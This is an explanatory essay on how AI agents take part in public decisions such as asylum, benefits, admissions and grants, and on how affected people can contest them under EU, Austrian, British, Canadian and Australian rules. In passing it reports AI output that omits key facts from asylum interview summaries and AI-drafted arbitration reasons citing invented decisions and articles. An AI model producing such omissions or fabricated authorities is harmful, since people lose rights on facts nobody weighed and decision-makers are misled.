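# Making AI agents' decisions in public life visible and open to challenge

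## What AI agents do in public decisions, and what it takes to contest one

Public authorities, universities and research funders decide who receives an allowance or asylum, which projects get funding and which applicants get a place. AI agents now do part of this work. An AI agent is an AI system, usually built around a language model, that carries out a task in several steps and uses tools such as databases, forms or e-mail. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions, an agent that receives an application can open the attached payslip, look up the rule, fill in the form and write the letter. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) uses a slightly narrower definition, limiting the term to systems that pursue complex and general goals, act with autonomy and affect their environment.

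In what follows, the affected person is the person or group whose rights, money, grade, paper or voice a decision concerns, and the responsible body is the agency, university, school, funder or conference in whose name the decision is made. A decision is contestable if the affected person can learn of it, understand it, dispute it before someone able to change it, and get a remedy. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that the Constitution requires this for much of what the US government decides about individuals, because the Due Process Clause entitles people to understandable notice and a chance to object.

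### Deciding, selecting and mediating

How an agent's mistake affects someone depends on the agent's role in the procedure. Sometimes the agent makes the decision, and its output takes effect without anyone looking at the case first. An automated marker that issues a grade works this way, and so might some of the agents in the United Arab Emirates' programme for government services. Lawyers call a decision "solely automated" when it has a legal or similarly significant effect and no person has a meaningful part in it.

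In other cases, an agent recommends an outcome or selects cases, and a person decides. An AI detector, for example, estimates whether an AI model wrote a text, and a teacher decides what to make of the score. In the UK, the Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that selects claims for Universal Credit, a welfare benefit, for review. The department says in IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* that its staff will always make the decision on a selected case. But being selected already burdens the claimant. Only 21% of the department's reviews find payment errors, according to the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, so roughly four in five put someone through the process and find nothing wrong. The department keeps some of the model's criteria confidential to protect the benefit system, which makes it hard for claimants to dispute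 their selection.

An agent can also mediate, by summarising a file, drafting a letter or filtering submissions for a human who then makes the decision. Institutions tend to treat this as the safe use. Schools Week's *DfE guidance suggests using AI to draft SEND support plans* describes government-backed UK guidance that lets school staff use AI to draft support plans for pupils with special educational needs, but tells them not to let it decide whether a pupil has such needs. That limit is sensible as long as the draft is only a draft, but whoever prepares a file also partly determines which facts the decision-maker will weigh.

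### How mediation can settle an outcome

The best documented case is in British asylum law. Since April 2026, every asylum caseworker at the Home Office, the interior ministry, has had a tool that summarizes transcripts of claimants' interviews, which can run to 50 pages or more. The tool is simpler than a full agent, but agents perform the same step as part of longer tasks. In *Asylum*, Norris (2026), then the responsible minister, assured Parliament that caseworkers cannot use the tool to decide a claim and must read all the evidence.

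The pilot seems to bear him out. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares 334 cases from a group with the tool and 95 from a group without it. Caseworkers with the tool got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, and a sample of decisions from the two groups held up about equally well in quality checks. But technical specialists had read every summary before any caseworker did, and had taken out the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. So the pilot measured the effect of summaries that had already passed a check. Live use has no such filter. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, which draws on ministers' letters and freedom-of-information replies, puts the share of summaries that specialists checked between April and July at 0.3%. (The group campaigns against AI in immigration decisions,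 and the total behind that percentage is an estimate.)

*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that 45 of the 203 summaries in that check failed, or 22%. This rate should not be compared directly with the pilot's 9%, because the two checks may have applied different standards. The marking form is more informative than the rate. Specialists score whether a summary left out the most important facts of the interview, but a low score on that point cannot make the summary fail. Omissions are also the errors a caseworker is least likely to catch. In the pilot, the summaries gave no references to the transcript because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. By contrast, MeriTalk reports that the chatbot US Social Security Administration staff use to search policy gives answers that link to the underlying documents. The claimant would spot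 a missing fact at once, but never sees the summary and may correct only the transcript.

Illingworth also argues that the 23 minutes saved would have been spent reading the transcript, so the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead. This slightly overstates the case, because someone who knows the outline of a story reads the full version faster, and pilot users did describe the summary as a refresher. None of this proves that a bad summary has caused anyone to be refused asylum, but it shows how one could. Barristers wrote in a legal opinion, reported by the immigration-law information service EIN, that the tools "create new text for the Decision-Maker to consider". If that text omits a fact and the caseworker does not go back to the transcript for it, nobody weighs the fact, the refusal is issued as the caseworker's own decision, and the file shows no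 decision by a machine.

The same can happen without AI. In Jordan, aid agencies have for years compared refugee households using a set of indicators such as income, debt, health and housing. The Undark opinion piece *How AI May Reshape Humanitarian Decisions About Refugees* (2026) argues that hardship becomes easier to act on when it fits the categories, and that other hardship may be overlooked even when it is urgent. A language model sorts cases faster and also uses categories that nobody wrote down.

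Syracuse University in New York State now has generative AI "conduct the first review" of applicants' school transcripts. The software converts grades to a uniform scale, gathers information on the high school and drafts a short summary for the application. "AI does not admit or deny any student," the dean of admissions says in Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. Even so, an applicant could lose a place if the software converts a grade wrongly and the human reader doesn't check it. The University of Pennsylvania also uses AI to interpret grading scales consistently, and classes the task as "administrative rather than evaluative", though the distinction is slight for a student whose school uses an unusual scale. At Caltech, an AI voice interviews some applicants about their research projects, and faculty and admissions officers then review the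 video, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). Those applicants know that AI took part, and the people deciding can check the original exchange.

The US Department of Transportation uses AI tools to check the backgrounds of lead scientists on shortlisted applications for research grants. The tools look for links to the Chinese Communist Party's leadership or to Russian oligarchs, including links through several layers of venture-capital funds. An adviser at the department described the screening in October 2026, according to The Vanguard USA's *DOT AI screens research grants for China, Russia links*, which relays a report by the trade outlet Nextgov/FCW. He did not say how many grants the tools had been used on, and there is no public evidence of a wrong result. But if the software confused a scientist with someone of the same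 name who had ties to a suspect fund, the scientist could lose the grant and assume the application was rejected for its science. The department's public register of automated systems does not list the screening, so the scientist would have little reason to ask whether it affected the decision.

Sometimes even the funder may not know that AI was used to assess a bid. A Polish company complained that outside experts had judged its bid for EU innovation money with third-party AI systems. The EU Ombudsman has opened an inquiry and asked, among other things, whether evaluators must disclose such use, as The Brussels Times' *EU Ombudsman probes risks of AI use in funding proposals evaluation* reports. The AAAI-26 conference used AI openly, placing AI-written reviews beside the human ones. The UK's main public research funder is beginning with past applications only, where a mistake can't harm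 an applicant. It is comparing what AI would have concluded with what people decided, according to Innovate UK's *UKRI modernises grant assessment for the age of AI*.

### Who has to answer

*Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) takes its definition of accountability from research on government. An actor is accountable to a forum when the forum can request information about what the actor did, discuss it with them, and sanction them. Kun holds that there is no accountability if the forum cannot impose a sanction. The forum may be a regulator, a manager or an electorate, and a court or appeals board also fits the definition. One of his examples is Clause 61 of Magna Carta (1215), which let four of 25 elected barons bring an offence before the king and claim redress, backed by the threat of force.

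An AI agent cannot answer for a public decision on its own. It can supply some information, but if someone asks why it refused a claim, its fluent reply is new output and may not match what led to the refusal. To reconstruct the decision, a forum needs the audit trail, which is the stored, time-stamped record of inputs, rules, agent steps and human actions. Running the agent again may not settle the question, because the result can vary. The Social Security Administration's chief AI officer considers agents ready for government work but still calls them "nondeterministic" and wants constant testing, MeriTalk reports. An agent can also concede a point in conversation but have no authority to reopen the case.

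Sanctions are the hardest part because an agent has no salary, post or good name to lose. When the Estonian Research Council announced a test of AI on grant applications, Mari Moora, vice rector for research at the University of Tartu, objected that human experts are personally responsible for their assessments, declare that they have no conflicts of interest and risk their reputations. ERR News' *Prorector* reports that she also doubts whether an applicant could meaningfully challenge a funding decision that rests on AI output. An agent's operator can correct it or switch it off, and Kun regards better future behaviour as the purpose of accountability. But a person or an organisation has to order and pay for that correction, and a forum can press that party. Kun therefore has the forum put its questions about the AI to a responsible party.

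Finding that party takes some work, because a chain of organisations and programs stands behind a single output:

- The model developer trains the language model.
- The vendor builds a product around the model, writes its instructions and connects its tools.
- The responsible body buys the product, sets the rules and acts in its own name.
- The official handles the case and may give sign-off, a person's approval of an agent's proposal before the decision takes effect.
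- The agent carries out the task.
- Sub-agents, which the agent starts, each handle a piece of it, such as reading one document.

Most of the organisations behind the asylum summariser are known. Open Rights Group's *Automating the hostile environment* records that the tool runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o in Microsoft's cloud, and that the Home Office developed it with a company called Methods Analytics. Even this took research from outside government, and Illingworth found no published government document that names the model.

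Each party in such a chain holds part of what a challenge may need and can point to someone else for the rest. A caseworker cannot explain why the model dropped a sentence, and the model's developer had no reason to see the file. *A Technical Typology* warns that agents can diffuse discretion away from human decision-makers in this way. Lawfare's contributors want agencies to address this through procurement contracts that require vendors to make decisions contestable and bar them from invoking trade secrecy against a challenge. The affected person should not have to work out who did what. She deals only with the responsible body, so it makes sense for that body to answer to her for the whole chain and settle with its suppliers afterwards.

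### What it takes to contest a decision

In an invented example, an allowance has an income limit of €1,900 a month. The agent correctly reads €2,060 from an applicant's payslip and drafts a refusal. The refusal is wrong because €180 of that sum is a one-off back payment, which the rules exclude. The applicant's countable income is €1,880, so they qualify.

To overturn the refusal, the applicant needs knowledge, reasons, a reviewer with power and a remedy. Knowledge comes through notice, which tells an affected person that a decision was made, what part an AI agent had in it and how to dispute it. If the letter doesn't mention the agent, she may assume that an official saw the back payment and counted it on purpose. She then has less reason to suspect a mistake and may never appeal. Asylum claimants are in this position today, since the Home Office does not tell them that AI summarised their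 interviews. Others may then have to object in their place. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026), a study of disputes over AI systems, finds that directly affected individuals usually start the challenge when harm is tangible, while public-interest groups also act for populations whose harm is diffuse or hard to attribute. A campaign group and two members of Parliament took six months to establish much of what is known about the asylum tools.

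Next she needs reasons she can check, such as "We counted €2,060 from your payslip", which lets her find the €180 herself. "Your income exceeds the limit" is too general for that. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) defines a decision as contestable if the person has enough information to support a demand for its revocation. The paper then examines how far a counterfactual explanation, which states what would have had to be different for the outcome to change, can provide that information.

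*Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (2025) draws on the philosopher Joel Walmsley for the view that people can contest a decision without fully understanding how it came about. The allowance case partly supports this view. The applicant doesn't need to know how a language model processes a payslip, but she does need the figure and the rule, because without them she can tell a reviewer only that she disagrees.

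The figure is no use to her unless someone can act on it. An appeal is a fresh look at the decision, made at the affected person's request. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) calls for an accessible channel and a prompt, impartial reconsideration. The reviewer must also be free to consider what the agent did not. Lawfare's contributors would give people the right to present factors that bear on the legal standard but that the automated process left out. The exclusion of back payments is one such factor. A reviewer who finds "income: €2,060" in a case summary and compares it with €1,900 will confirm the refusal in good faith.

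This danger extends to courts. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that British immigration judges are allowed to use Microsoft's Copilot to outline cases, summarise evidence and list disputed issues. Under their instructions, they cannot use it for analysis and remain solely responsible for the judgment. Even so, if AI has already summarised a claimant's interview, the judge may use a second AI summary to prepare for her appeal.

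Finally, a successful appeal has to lead to a remedy. Software engineers have given this little thought. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) surveys technical work on agents and finds only two systems or designs with a clear description of recovery or rollback. It finds one clear instance of contestability, which came from general design research and did not involve a running agent. Many systems can retry a failed task, but a retry does not recall an e-mail or restore a cancelled payment, and may make matters worse. In the allowance case, the responsible body can easily correct the letter, but it also owes the applicant the allowance for the months she went without it, and has to correct the €2,060 in every other file to which the agent passed it.

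## Deciding what an agent may decide and who answers for it

The responsible body in the allowance example could have prevented the wrong refusal by deciding, before anyone applied, which steps the agent would complete alone and which it would only prepare. It makes more sense to decide this task by task than for the whole system. In a single case, one agent may copy a figure, interpret a rule, send a letter and stop a payment, and stopping a payment by mistake does far more damage than copying a figure wrongly.

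### Sorting tasks before deployment

The body should first check whether the law lets it take the decision, and whether it may do so without a person. Austrian law, for example, has required a human being to approve each administrative decision, according to the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, the explanatory notes to a 2026 bill. Under such a rule, an agent may prepare a refusal but a person must approve it, however accurate the agent is.

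The next consideration is discretion, the room for judgement that a rule leaves. Comparing €1,880 with a limit of €1,900 takes none. Working out whether a payment was a one-off may take some if the employer described it badly on the payslip. Deciding whether to waive a repayment because it would cause hardship takes a lot, and the applicant may have circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the instructions.

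Severity depends on what the affected person loses and how soon. A month without an allowance is an inconvenience for someone with savings, but someone without them may miss the rent. The body usually can't tell which is the case, so it is safer to plan for someone without savings.

A decision can be harder to reverse than it seems. The body can withdraw a letter in a minute, but it can't undo an eviction that followed from it. Mistakes in the applicant's favour can also be awkward to reverse. ÖRAK (2026), the Austrian bar association, asks whether someone would have to repay a benefit they spent in good faith if the authority later cancelled the automated decision that granted it.

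Last, the body should write down which official can reverse the result. That official needs access to the case, the power to order a payment and enough time to use both. If the body can't name such an official, the agent shouldn't be making the decision.

For the invented allowance, the result might look like this:

| Task | Room for judgement | Harm if wrong | Can the body undo it? | Who completes it |
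|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the income from the payslip | None | Small until someone relies on the figure | Yes | Agent |
| Decide whether a payment was a one-off | Some | May cost the applicant the allowance | Yes, if someone notices | Official, on the agent's proposal |
| Grant the allowance | None once the facts are settled | Possible repayment later | Partly | Agent, if the law permits |
| Refuse the allowance | None once the facts are settled | Months without the money | Partly | Official |
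| Waive a repayment for hardship | A lot | Debt the person can't pay | Partly | Official |

The table treats granting and refusing differently, even though both result from the same calculation, because a wrong refusal does more harm than a wrong grant. But if officials handle every refusal, applicants over the limit wait longer for an answer than those under it.

The body also has to build the sorting into the agent's permissions. An agent chooses some of its own steps, so giving it an account without access to the payment system is a stronger safeguard than a written instruction not to stop payments. The sorting also goes out of date. If the legislature adds a hardship exception to the income limit, a task that required no judgement now requires some, and the body has to classify it again.

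The United Arab Emirates started with a quota. The cabinet wants agents in half of government sectors, services and operations within two years, for "autonomous execution and decision-making", according to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*. The government will assess ministers and directors general partly on how quickly they adopt the technology, which gives officials a reason to call a task suitable for an agent when it may not be.

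The UAE has said little publicly about how it classifies tasks. UAE Government (2026) refers to "authorised tasks" and to human support when needed, but gives no criteria for authorising a task. The government's design guide for ministries, available only in Arabic, may contain some. The first agents are more limited than the overall plan. The National describes tools for tax auditing, procurement, customer service and IT support, most of which help staff check data or find information. As described, none of them refuses anyone anything. The tax agent would matter most if it also chose whom to audit, but the description doesn't make clear whether it does.

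### What EU law forbids

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already restricts solely automated decisions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) lists the refusal of a social benefit among the legal effects Article 22 covers.

The article permits such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person gives explicit consent. Public authorities will mostly have to rely on legislation, because someone who depends on an allowance is hardly free to refuse consent. An automated decision may use health data, ethnicity and other specially protected information only with explicit consent or on grounds of substantial public interest.

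Most disputes are about what "solely" means. In guidelines from 2017, the EU's data protection authorities wrote that human involvement has to be more than "a token review". (A later section covers whether officials' approval is more than that in practice.) They also read Article 22 as a prohibition, so a body that ignores it breaks the law even if nobody complains. Rijo reports that the European Commission later tried to change that reading, but in October 2026 he still described Article 22 as the provision restricting these decisions in the EU.

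In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice widened the reach of Article 22 in a case about the German credit bureau SCHUFA. It held that a credit score can itself be the automated decision if the bank or landlord who receives it "draws strongly" on it. A body therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by having an official make the formal decision, if that official relies heavily on the agent's output. If caseworkers refuse nearly everyone whom an agent marks as ineligible, the marking may be the decision, although they could also rarely disagree because the agent is usually right.

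It is less clear whether the ruling covers the kind of summary that British asylum caseworkers use. (British law now has its own rule, but agencies in the EU could easily adopt similar tools.) Unlike a score, a summary need not point towards an outcome. Still, an official who decides from the summary alone has drawn on it about as strongly as possible.

The Dutch data protection authority applied Article 22 to Uber in a case made public in August 2026. Working with its French counterpart, it fined the company €824,990,000 for automated decisions about drivers, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The case began when a French human rights association complained on behalf of more than 170 drivers. Article 22 applies equally to a private platform that cuts off a driver's income and a public agency that cuts off an allowance.

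Between 2018 and 2022, Uber suspended drivers whom its systems flagged for possible fraud, for instance because they seemed to have taken detours to inflate a fare. The authority says that computers also permanently deactivated some drivers with low customer ratings. Uber replies, in a wire report carried by Euronext, that the suspensions were usually brief and that it has never automated a permanent deactivation. But even a driver suspended for only a week loses that week's income unless someone pays it back. Just Auto reports that Uber has filed an appeal, so the finding isn't final.

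According to a National Law Review commentary on the fine, routine approval of a system's recommendations probably wouldn't have been enough either, because a reviewer needs the information, authority and ability to depart from them.

### Germany's limit and Austria's new law

Article 22 lets national legislatures authorise automated decisions. *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen* (Cornelißen, 2026) compares Germany and Austria, which have done so very differently. Germany permits a fully automated administrative act only where a legal provision allows it and the authority has neither discretion nor any margin of assessment. Under that rule, an agent could check income against the limit if a provision allowed it, but it could never decide a hardship waiver.

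Austria's new law has no such limit. According to its explanatory notes, discretion does not automatically rule out automation, for example if the administration has laid down in advance how officials should exercise it. This is reasonable up to a point, since many authorities already standardise their discretion through internal guidelines. But legislatures also grant discretion to cover cases the guidelines didn't foresee, and an agent that applies the guidelines will treat those cases like all the others.

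Parliament didn't choose the subject areas. The responsible ministry names them by regulation, and if it hasn't, the individual authority may issue its own. The authority has to publish the list on its website, and it may automate only cases that begin after publication. It must also keep a "determining influence" over the process, for which the law sets minimum requirements:

- The system must be sufficiently traceable. For AI, the notes extend this to the training data.
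- The authority, or one above it, must run and document a test phase before use.
- Staff must be able to stop a case and pass it to a person for as long as that is technically possible.
- The authority must carry out continuing checks. According to the notes, caseworkers look at samples and not at every decision.

Each decision carries a statement that it was fully automated, in place of a caseworker's name. The recipient has two weeks to object and doesn't have to give a reason. An objection cancels the decision, and a person has to issue the new one. In one respect this protects people better than an ordinary appeal, because they don't need to find the mistake first. But they must still suspect one, or at least want a second look, within the two weeks.

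The protection was broader in the draft. According to epicenter.works' *AVG-Novelle* (2026), a summary of objections by an Austrian digital rights group, the draft let people insist on human handling before any decision was issued. ÖRAK had worried that many people without a lawyer wouldn't know about this right and had asked for compulsory notices. The government instead dropped the right. The two-week objection also doesn't apply to automated penalty notices, which people have to challenge through the existing remedies. ÖRAK had already criticised the draft for protecting people less against penalties than against other decisions, although penalties are typically more intrusive.

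The government argues that automating high-volume, routine decisions would leave staff more time for complicated cases. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, says that only mass decisions such as those on uniform funding applications qualify, and that individual building permits do not. A ministry representative added at the committee stage that AI would not weigh evidence, according to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026). The government's argument is reasonable for fee notices, where an official would otherwise approve thousands of nearly identical letters.

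These limits, however, depend on regulations that ministries have yet to write. In an exchange with the Austrian chamber of commerce, epicenter.works (2026) objected that the bill contains no restriction to simple, standardised procedures. The group wants the law itself to exclude subjects such as asylum and social assistance. The government promises in its press release, APA-OTS's *QR-Code statt Zettelwirtschaft* (2026), that a human always has the last word. Under the law as Cornelißen describes it, a human has the last word when the person affected objects, but otherwise looks at the decision only if it turns up in a sample or someone intervenes.

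Veit Dengler, a member of parliament without a party group, objected that the law does not distinguish between conventional automation and generative AI. This may be the most serious criticism. A fee calculator gives the same result for the same input, and an official can follow the calculation. A language model may give different results, and an official may be unable to follow how it reached them. The government answers that its safeguards apply to every technical system, including AI. But epicenter.works asks what error rate would count as passing the test phase, and what traceability means for a model whose workings nobody can fully explain. Few language models will meet the traceability requirement unless authorities read it loosely, in which case it won't exclude much. Cornelißen advises developers to use rule-based systems wherever they are good enough.

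The lower house still passed the bill on 23 September 2026, with the governing parties voting for it and the Freedom Party and the Greens against. In the debate, Markus Tschank of the Freedom Party called it "too vague, too far-reaching and constitutionally questionable", according to APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026). The upper house approved it on 8 October, as APA-OTS's *KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) reports. It takes effect at the end of the day on which the government promulgates it.

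The tasks have not yet been sorted. The government holds that the bill meets the requirements of Article 22. But in the Austrian Parliament's *Vorblatt und WFA*, the impact statement attached to the bill, it says nobody can assess the data protection risks until an authority chooses a subject area. ÖRAK therefore asked for a compulsory consultation, before any such regulation is issued, on whether a procedure is suitable.

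### Britain, Canada and the AI Act

Britain has reversed its default rule on significant automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK's version of the GDPR with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect on 5 February 2026. According to Rijo, the law now permits such decisions subject to safeguards, except where they involve specially protected data. This makes it legally easier for an authority to automate refusals of an income-based allowance. The stricter rules should still cover many disability benefit claims, because these usually contain health data.

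Canada's federal Directive on Automated Decision-Making sets stricter rules for systems whose decisions have more serious effects. A department answers a questionnaire about a planned system, and the answers determine which of four impact levels the system is assigned. Effects are slight, brief and reversible at Level I, moderate and probably reversible at Level II, serious and hard to reverse at Level III, and very serious and irreversible at Level IV. A system may decide without direct human involvement at Levels I and II, but a person must make the final decision at Levels III and IV.

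The German and Canadian tests can give different answers for the same task. Refusing an allowance because the applicant's income exceeds the limit involves no discretion, so Germany could automate it, while a Canadian department might rate the consequences as serious enough to need a person to decide. A small discretionary grant could need a person to decide in Germany but not in Canada. A body that sorts its own tasks would do well to apply both tests and follow the stricter result.

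The EU's AI Act will add duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including AI that authorities use to decide on essential public benefits. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law passed this year, postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, as Cornelißen notes. They will cover some agents that Article 22 doesn't reach. According to the National Law Review, AI used in employment decisions may be high-risk even where a person formally decides, and the same should hold for benefits. The person overseeing the system must be able to understand its output and, where appropriate, disregard or reverse it. Before December 2027, a European authority planning an agent mainly has to satisfy Article 22 and its national procedural law. If it ignores the later duties, it may have to rebuild the system within a year or so of launch.

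### A court's answer in Quebec

Older rules about delegation can also limit an agent. In 2026 the Quebec Superior Court set aside an arbitrator's award against a health care provider that had claimed about C$1.2 million from the province's health ministry for residential placements. The arbitrator had rejected the claim as too late. He had used AI to draft his reasons, and the provider's lawyers found nonexistent legal articles and four invented decisions in them. Mondaq carries a lawyer's commentary on the case.

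The court relied on the principle that someone who holds a delegated power may not pass it on. In Canadian law this is a presumption that applies to decisions requiring real judgement, not to clerical work. The court did not object to using AI for research or administrative tasks. It did object to using AI to write the reasons, because the parties were entitled to expect that the person deciding their dispute had worked out the reasons personally.

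The ruling does not apply directly to a benefits office. The court relied partly on the fact that the parties had chosen this arbitrator and that he had to keep his deliberations secret, and neither is true of an official who processes allowances. Statute can also override the presumption, although Canadian courts then ask whether the law set standards to guide whoever received the power. Even so, the judgment raises a problem for agencies that let an agent draft refusals. An official who settles the outcome first and has the agent put the official's reasons into words has still decided, but if the agent supplies the reasons and the official adopts them, it is hard to say what the official contributed.

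### Whether agents leave a gap in responsibility

In Quebec there was an arbitrator to hold responsible. A fully automated decision in Austria has no such person behind it, which is the starting point for the argument about a "responsibility gap". Nobody approved the individual decision, and neither the agent's developer nor the people who deployed it could have foreseen the particular mistake. If blame requires that someone knew or should have known, there may be nobody to blame. Süleyman Zorba of the Greens made a version of this argument in the Austrian parliament, saying that the bill leaves open who is responsible for errors.

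The usual reply is that the responsible body always answers for a decision, because the decision goes out in its name. This is right when it comes to correcting the decision. An Austrian who objects to an automated fee notice doesn't have to show whether the vendor, the model or a badly written instruction caused the error. The objection cancels the notice, and the authority has to issue a new one.

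Compensation is harder because, as ÖRAK points out, claims for damages against the Austrian state involve an examination of fault. The association asks how a court is supposed to examine whether anyone was at fault if the law attributes a decision only to "the authority". It wants final responsibility to rest with a human being, even where no human approves the individual decision.

One answer is to look for fault earlier, among the people who decided that the task was suitable for an agent, accepted the test results or were supposed to carry out the checks. If the agent went on refusing people because it counted back payments, and nobody looked at a sample for six months, an identifiable person neglected a duty. This is another reason to have a named official sign the classification of each task. But this answer works only if the duties are precise enough for a breach to be proved. ÖRAK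 complains that the bill does not make clear when a test phase or a programme of checks is sufficient. Without a threshold, it is difficult to show that anybody fell short, and the person who lost money may recover nothing. The gap is therefore real here, but it comes more from vague duties than from the technology, and a legislature could narrow it by setting the thresholds.

The Austrian law also lets a chatbot help people write and submit applications. ÖRAK notes that this gives the administration some responsibility, and possibly liability, for what applicants submit. It also doubts that an authority could in good faith hold a defective application against an applicant when the authority's own chatbot helped write it.

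The reply is weakest on vendor contracts. The Austrian law doesn't settle whether the authority, the manufacturer or the operator is liable when a system decides wrongly, and Cornelißen advises the parties to agree on this in the contract. The contract can't take away the affected person's right to object, but it can leave the authority formally responsible for something it doesn't control.

Suppose the allowance agency buys its agent as a hosted service. If the vendor keeps the logs and treats them as a trade secret, the agency can cancel the refusal but can't find out why the agent counted the back payment, or who else was affected. If the vendor may replace the underlying model without notice, the agency could end up running a system that its documented test doesn't cover. According to the Austrian notes, even an adaptation to new case law requires fresh approval and a new test phase.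 An authority can't meet that requirement if it only learns of a change afterwards. A cap on the vendor's liability leaves the agency to pay for the mistakes and gives the only company able to fix them little financial reason to do so quickly.

Building the system in-house would remove some of these problems. According to a press release from the Greens, a partisan source, nobody on the Austrian committee could say which AI systems the authorities would use, where they would run or who would control them (Grüne, 2026). A member of the governing parties said the authorities would build their own. But an authority that does so might still rely on an outside company's language model, as the Home Office does for its asylum summaries, and would then need the same guarantees from that company.

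Before an agency lets an agent issue refusals, it should therefore secure access to the logs, control over version changes and the power to switch the agent off. Without these, it can still use the agent to copy figures and prepare drafts, as long as its officials check both against the original documents.

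## Telling the public and the affected person that an agent took part

An applicant can't see how the allowance agency has divided the work between its agent and its officials. The agency can tell the public about the agent by listing it in a register, a public list of the automated systems that a government or body uses. It can also send an applicant a notice that the agent worked on her case. An applicant who gets no notice has to suspect that software was involved, find the right entry in the register and guess whether it applied to her. If the agency sends notices but keeps no register, a journalist or legal charity can't see that the same agent handles thousands of cases.

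In Michigan, a civil liberties group learned by chance that the state was using AI to check food-assistance payments before issuing them, after an official mentioned it to a state Senate subcommittee. By then the tool had reviewed 17,500 cases in three months, according to Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*. The group had to file a records request to ask what evidence the state had that the tool worked, and whether it made more mistakes with applicants who speak English as a second language.

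### What each disclosure should contain

For the invented allowance, the two disclosures might read like this:

| Field | Register entry, for everyone | Notice, for one applicant |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's role | Reads payslips and proposes which payments count as income | "An AI agent read your March payslip and proposed counting all of it" |
| Data used | Payslips and earlier claims | "Your payslip of 31 March, which shows €2,060" |
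| Human decider | The office that decides, and what its officials check | The official or team that refused the claim |
| How to dispute | The appeal route, and a contact for complaints about the system | A phone number, an address and the case number |
| Deadline | The general time limit | The last day on which she can object |

The role is the easiest field to fill in badly. "We use AI to support our staff" could describe a spelling checker or a system that picks out the claims to refuse. A useful entry has a specific verb, such as "reads", "ranks" or "drafts". If no official looked at the case, the notice should say so where the official's name would go, as under Austria's new law. The notice should also give the title of the register entry, so that the applicant can look up the system and a charity that sees several such letters can tell that they concern the same agent.

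### How registers perform

In October 2025, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), which regulates freedom of information, searched the websites of 23 agencies much as a member of the public would. All 23 have legal authority to automate decisions. Australia's publication scheme requires agencies to publish how they make decisions that affect people. Four agencies (17%) disclosed that they used automation in decisions, nine (39%) referred to it without confirming that they used it, and ten (43%) didn't mention it, according to the OAIC's *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act*. None had published a policy on when and how it automates decisions.

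These figures don't show that 19 agencies are hiding something, because an agency may have the authority to automate and never use it, and the OAIC didn't ask the agencies whether they did. Among the ten that didn't mention automation, it found outside evidence of use at only one, a regulator whose online portal calculates fees. The regulator had stated publicly that it doesn't use AI in its decisions without human oversight. That may well be true, because a fee calculator needn't involve AI, but a reader could easily conclude that people work out the fees. The OAIC therefore wants agencies to disclose every type of automation, from simple calculators to machine learning, the decisions they use it for, and the statute that allows it.

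Even the four open agencies didn't make clear how they used automation. When Services Australia, which pays benefits, collects people's data, it does tell them that a service uses or may use automation. This notice reaches the affected person, but it comes before any decision, and "may" leaves her unsure whether the agency used automation in her case.

Under section 10 of Australia's Freedom of Information Act, a person must not suffer from a rule that an agency failed to publish if knowing about it would have let her lawfully avoid the harm. This might help an applicant who would have sent a second document had she known how a system reads payslips, but she would first have to discover the rule.

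Since February 2025, Australia has also required agencies to publish a statement on how they use AI, but ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026) reports that many statements are hard to find or uninformative. Statements can also change after a decision, so an affected person may need the version that applied on the day. A project described in ANU Cybernetics' *About this tracker* keeps dated copies for comparison. From 10 December 2026, privacy policies will have to disclose when a computer program makes or substantially shapes a decision that significantly affects people, according to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, though someone whose claim has failed is unlikely to look there for the reason.

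Canada published a single list of its federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses all 409 entries, which come from 42 of the more than 200 federal organisations. Entries include details such as the system's name, purpose, developer, main users, data sources and expected results. The paper mentions no field for who makes the final decision, how staff check the output or how an affected person can object. The researchers call this "visibility without contestability".

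One of the systems, a border agency tool called SSAName3, flags travellers and goods as high-risk. Its entry shows that it draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system on the list. But the entry has almost nothing on how officers treat a flag, so a traveller who is pulled aside can't learn from it whether the flag required the officer to stop her or was only advisory. Someone whose visa application went through Chinook, a tool the immigration department uses to process applications, won't find that name on the list. The department may have left it out or entered it under another name.

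This criticism is somewhat harsh on the register as a whole, since about 86% of the systems are for government staff and only 21.4% of the entries record any use of personal information. A translation tool hardly needs an appeal route. But some internal systems may need one, such as the Home Office's asylum summariser. The researchers also studied only the register, not the systems, so they can't tell how border officers use the flags. Their more practical finding is that the published entries often lack the information needed to ask such questions. Almost a quarter don't specify what data the system uses, and readers can't count on finding the details elsewhere. Federal rules require departments to publish impact assessments for automated decision systems, but a separate count that the paper cites found public government assessments for only 4% of 303 automated tools.

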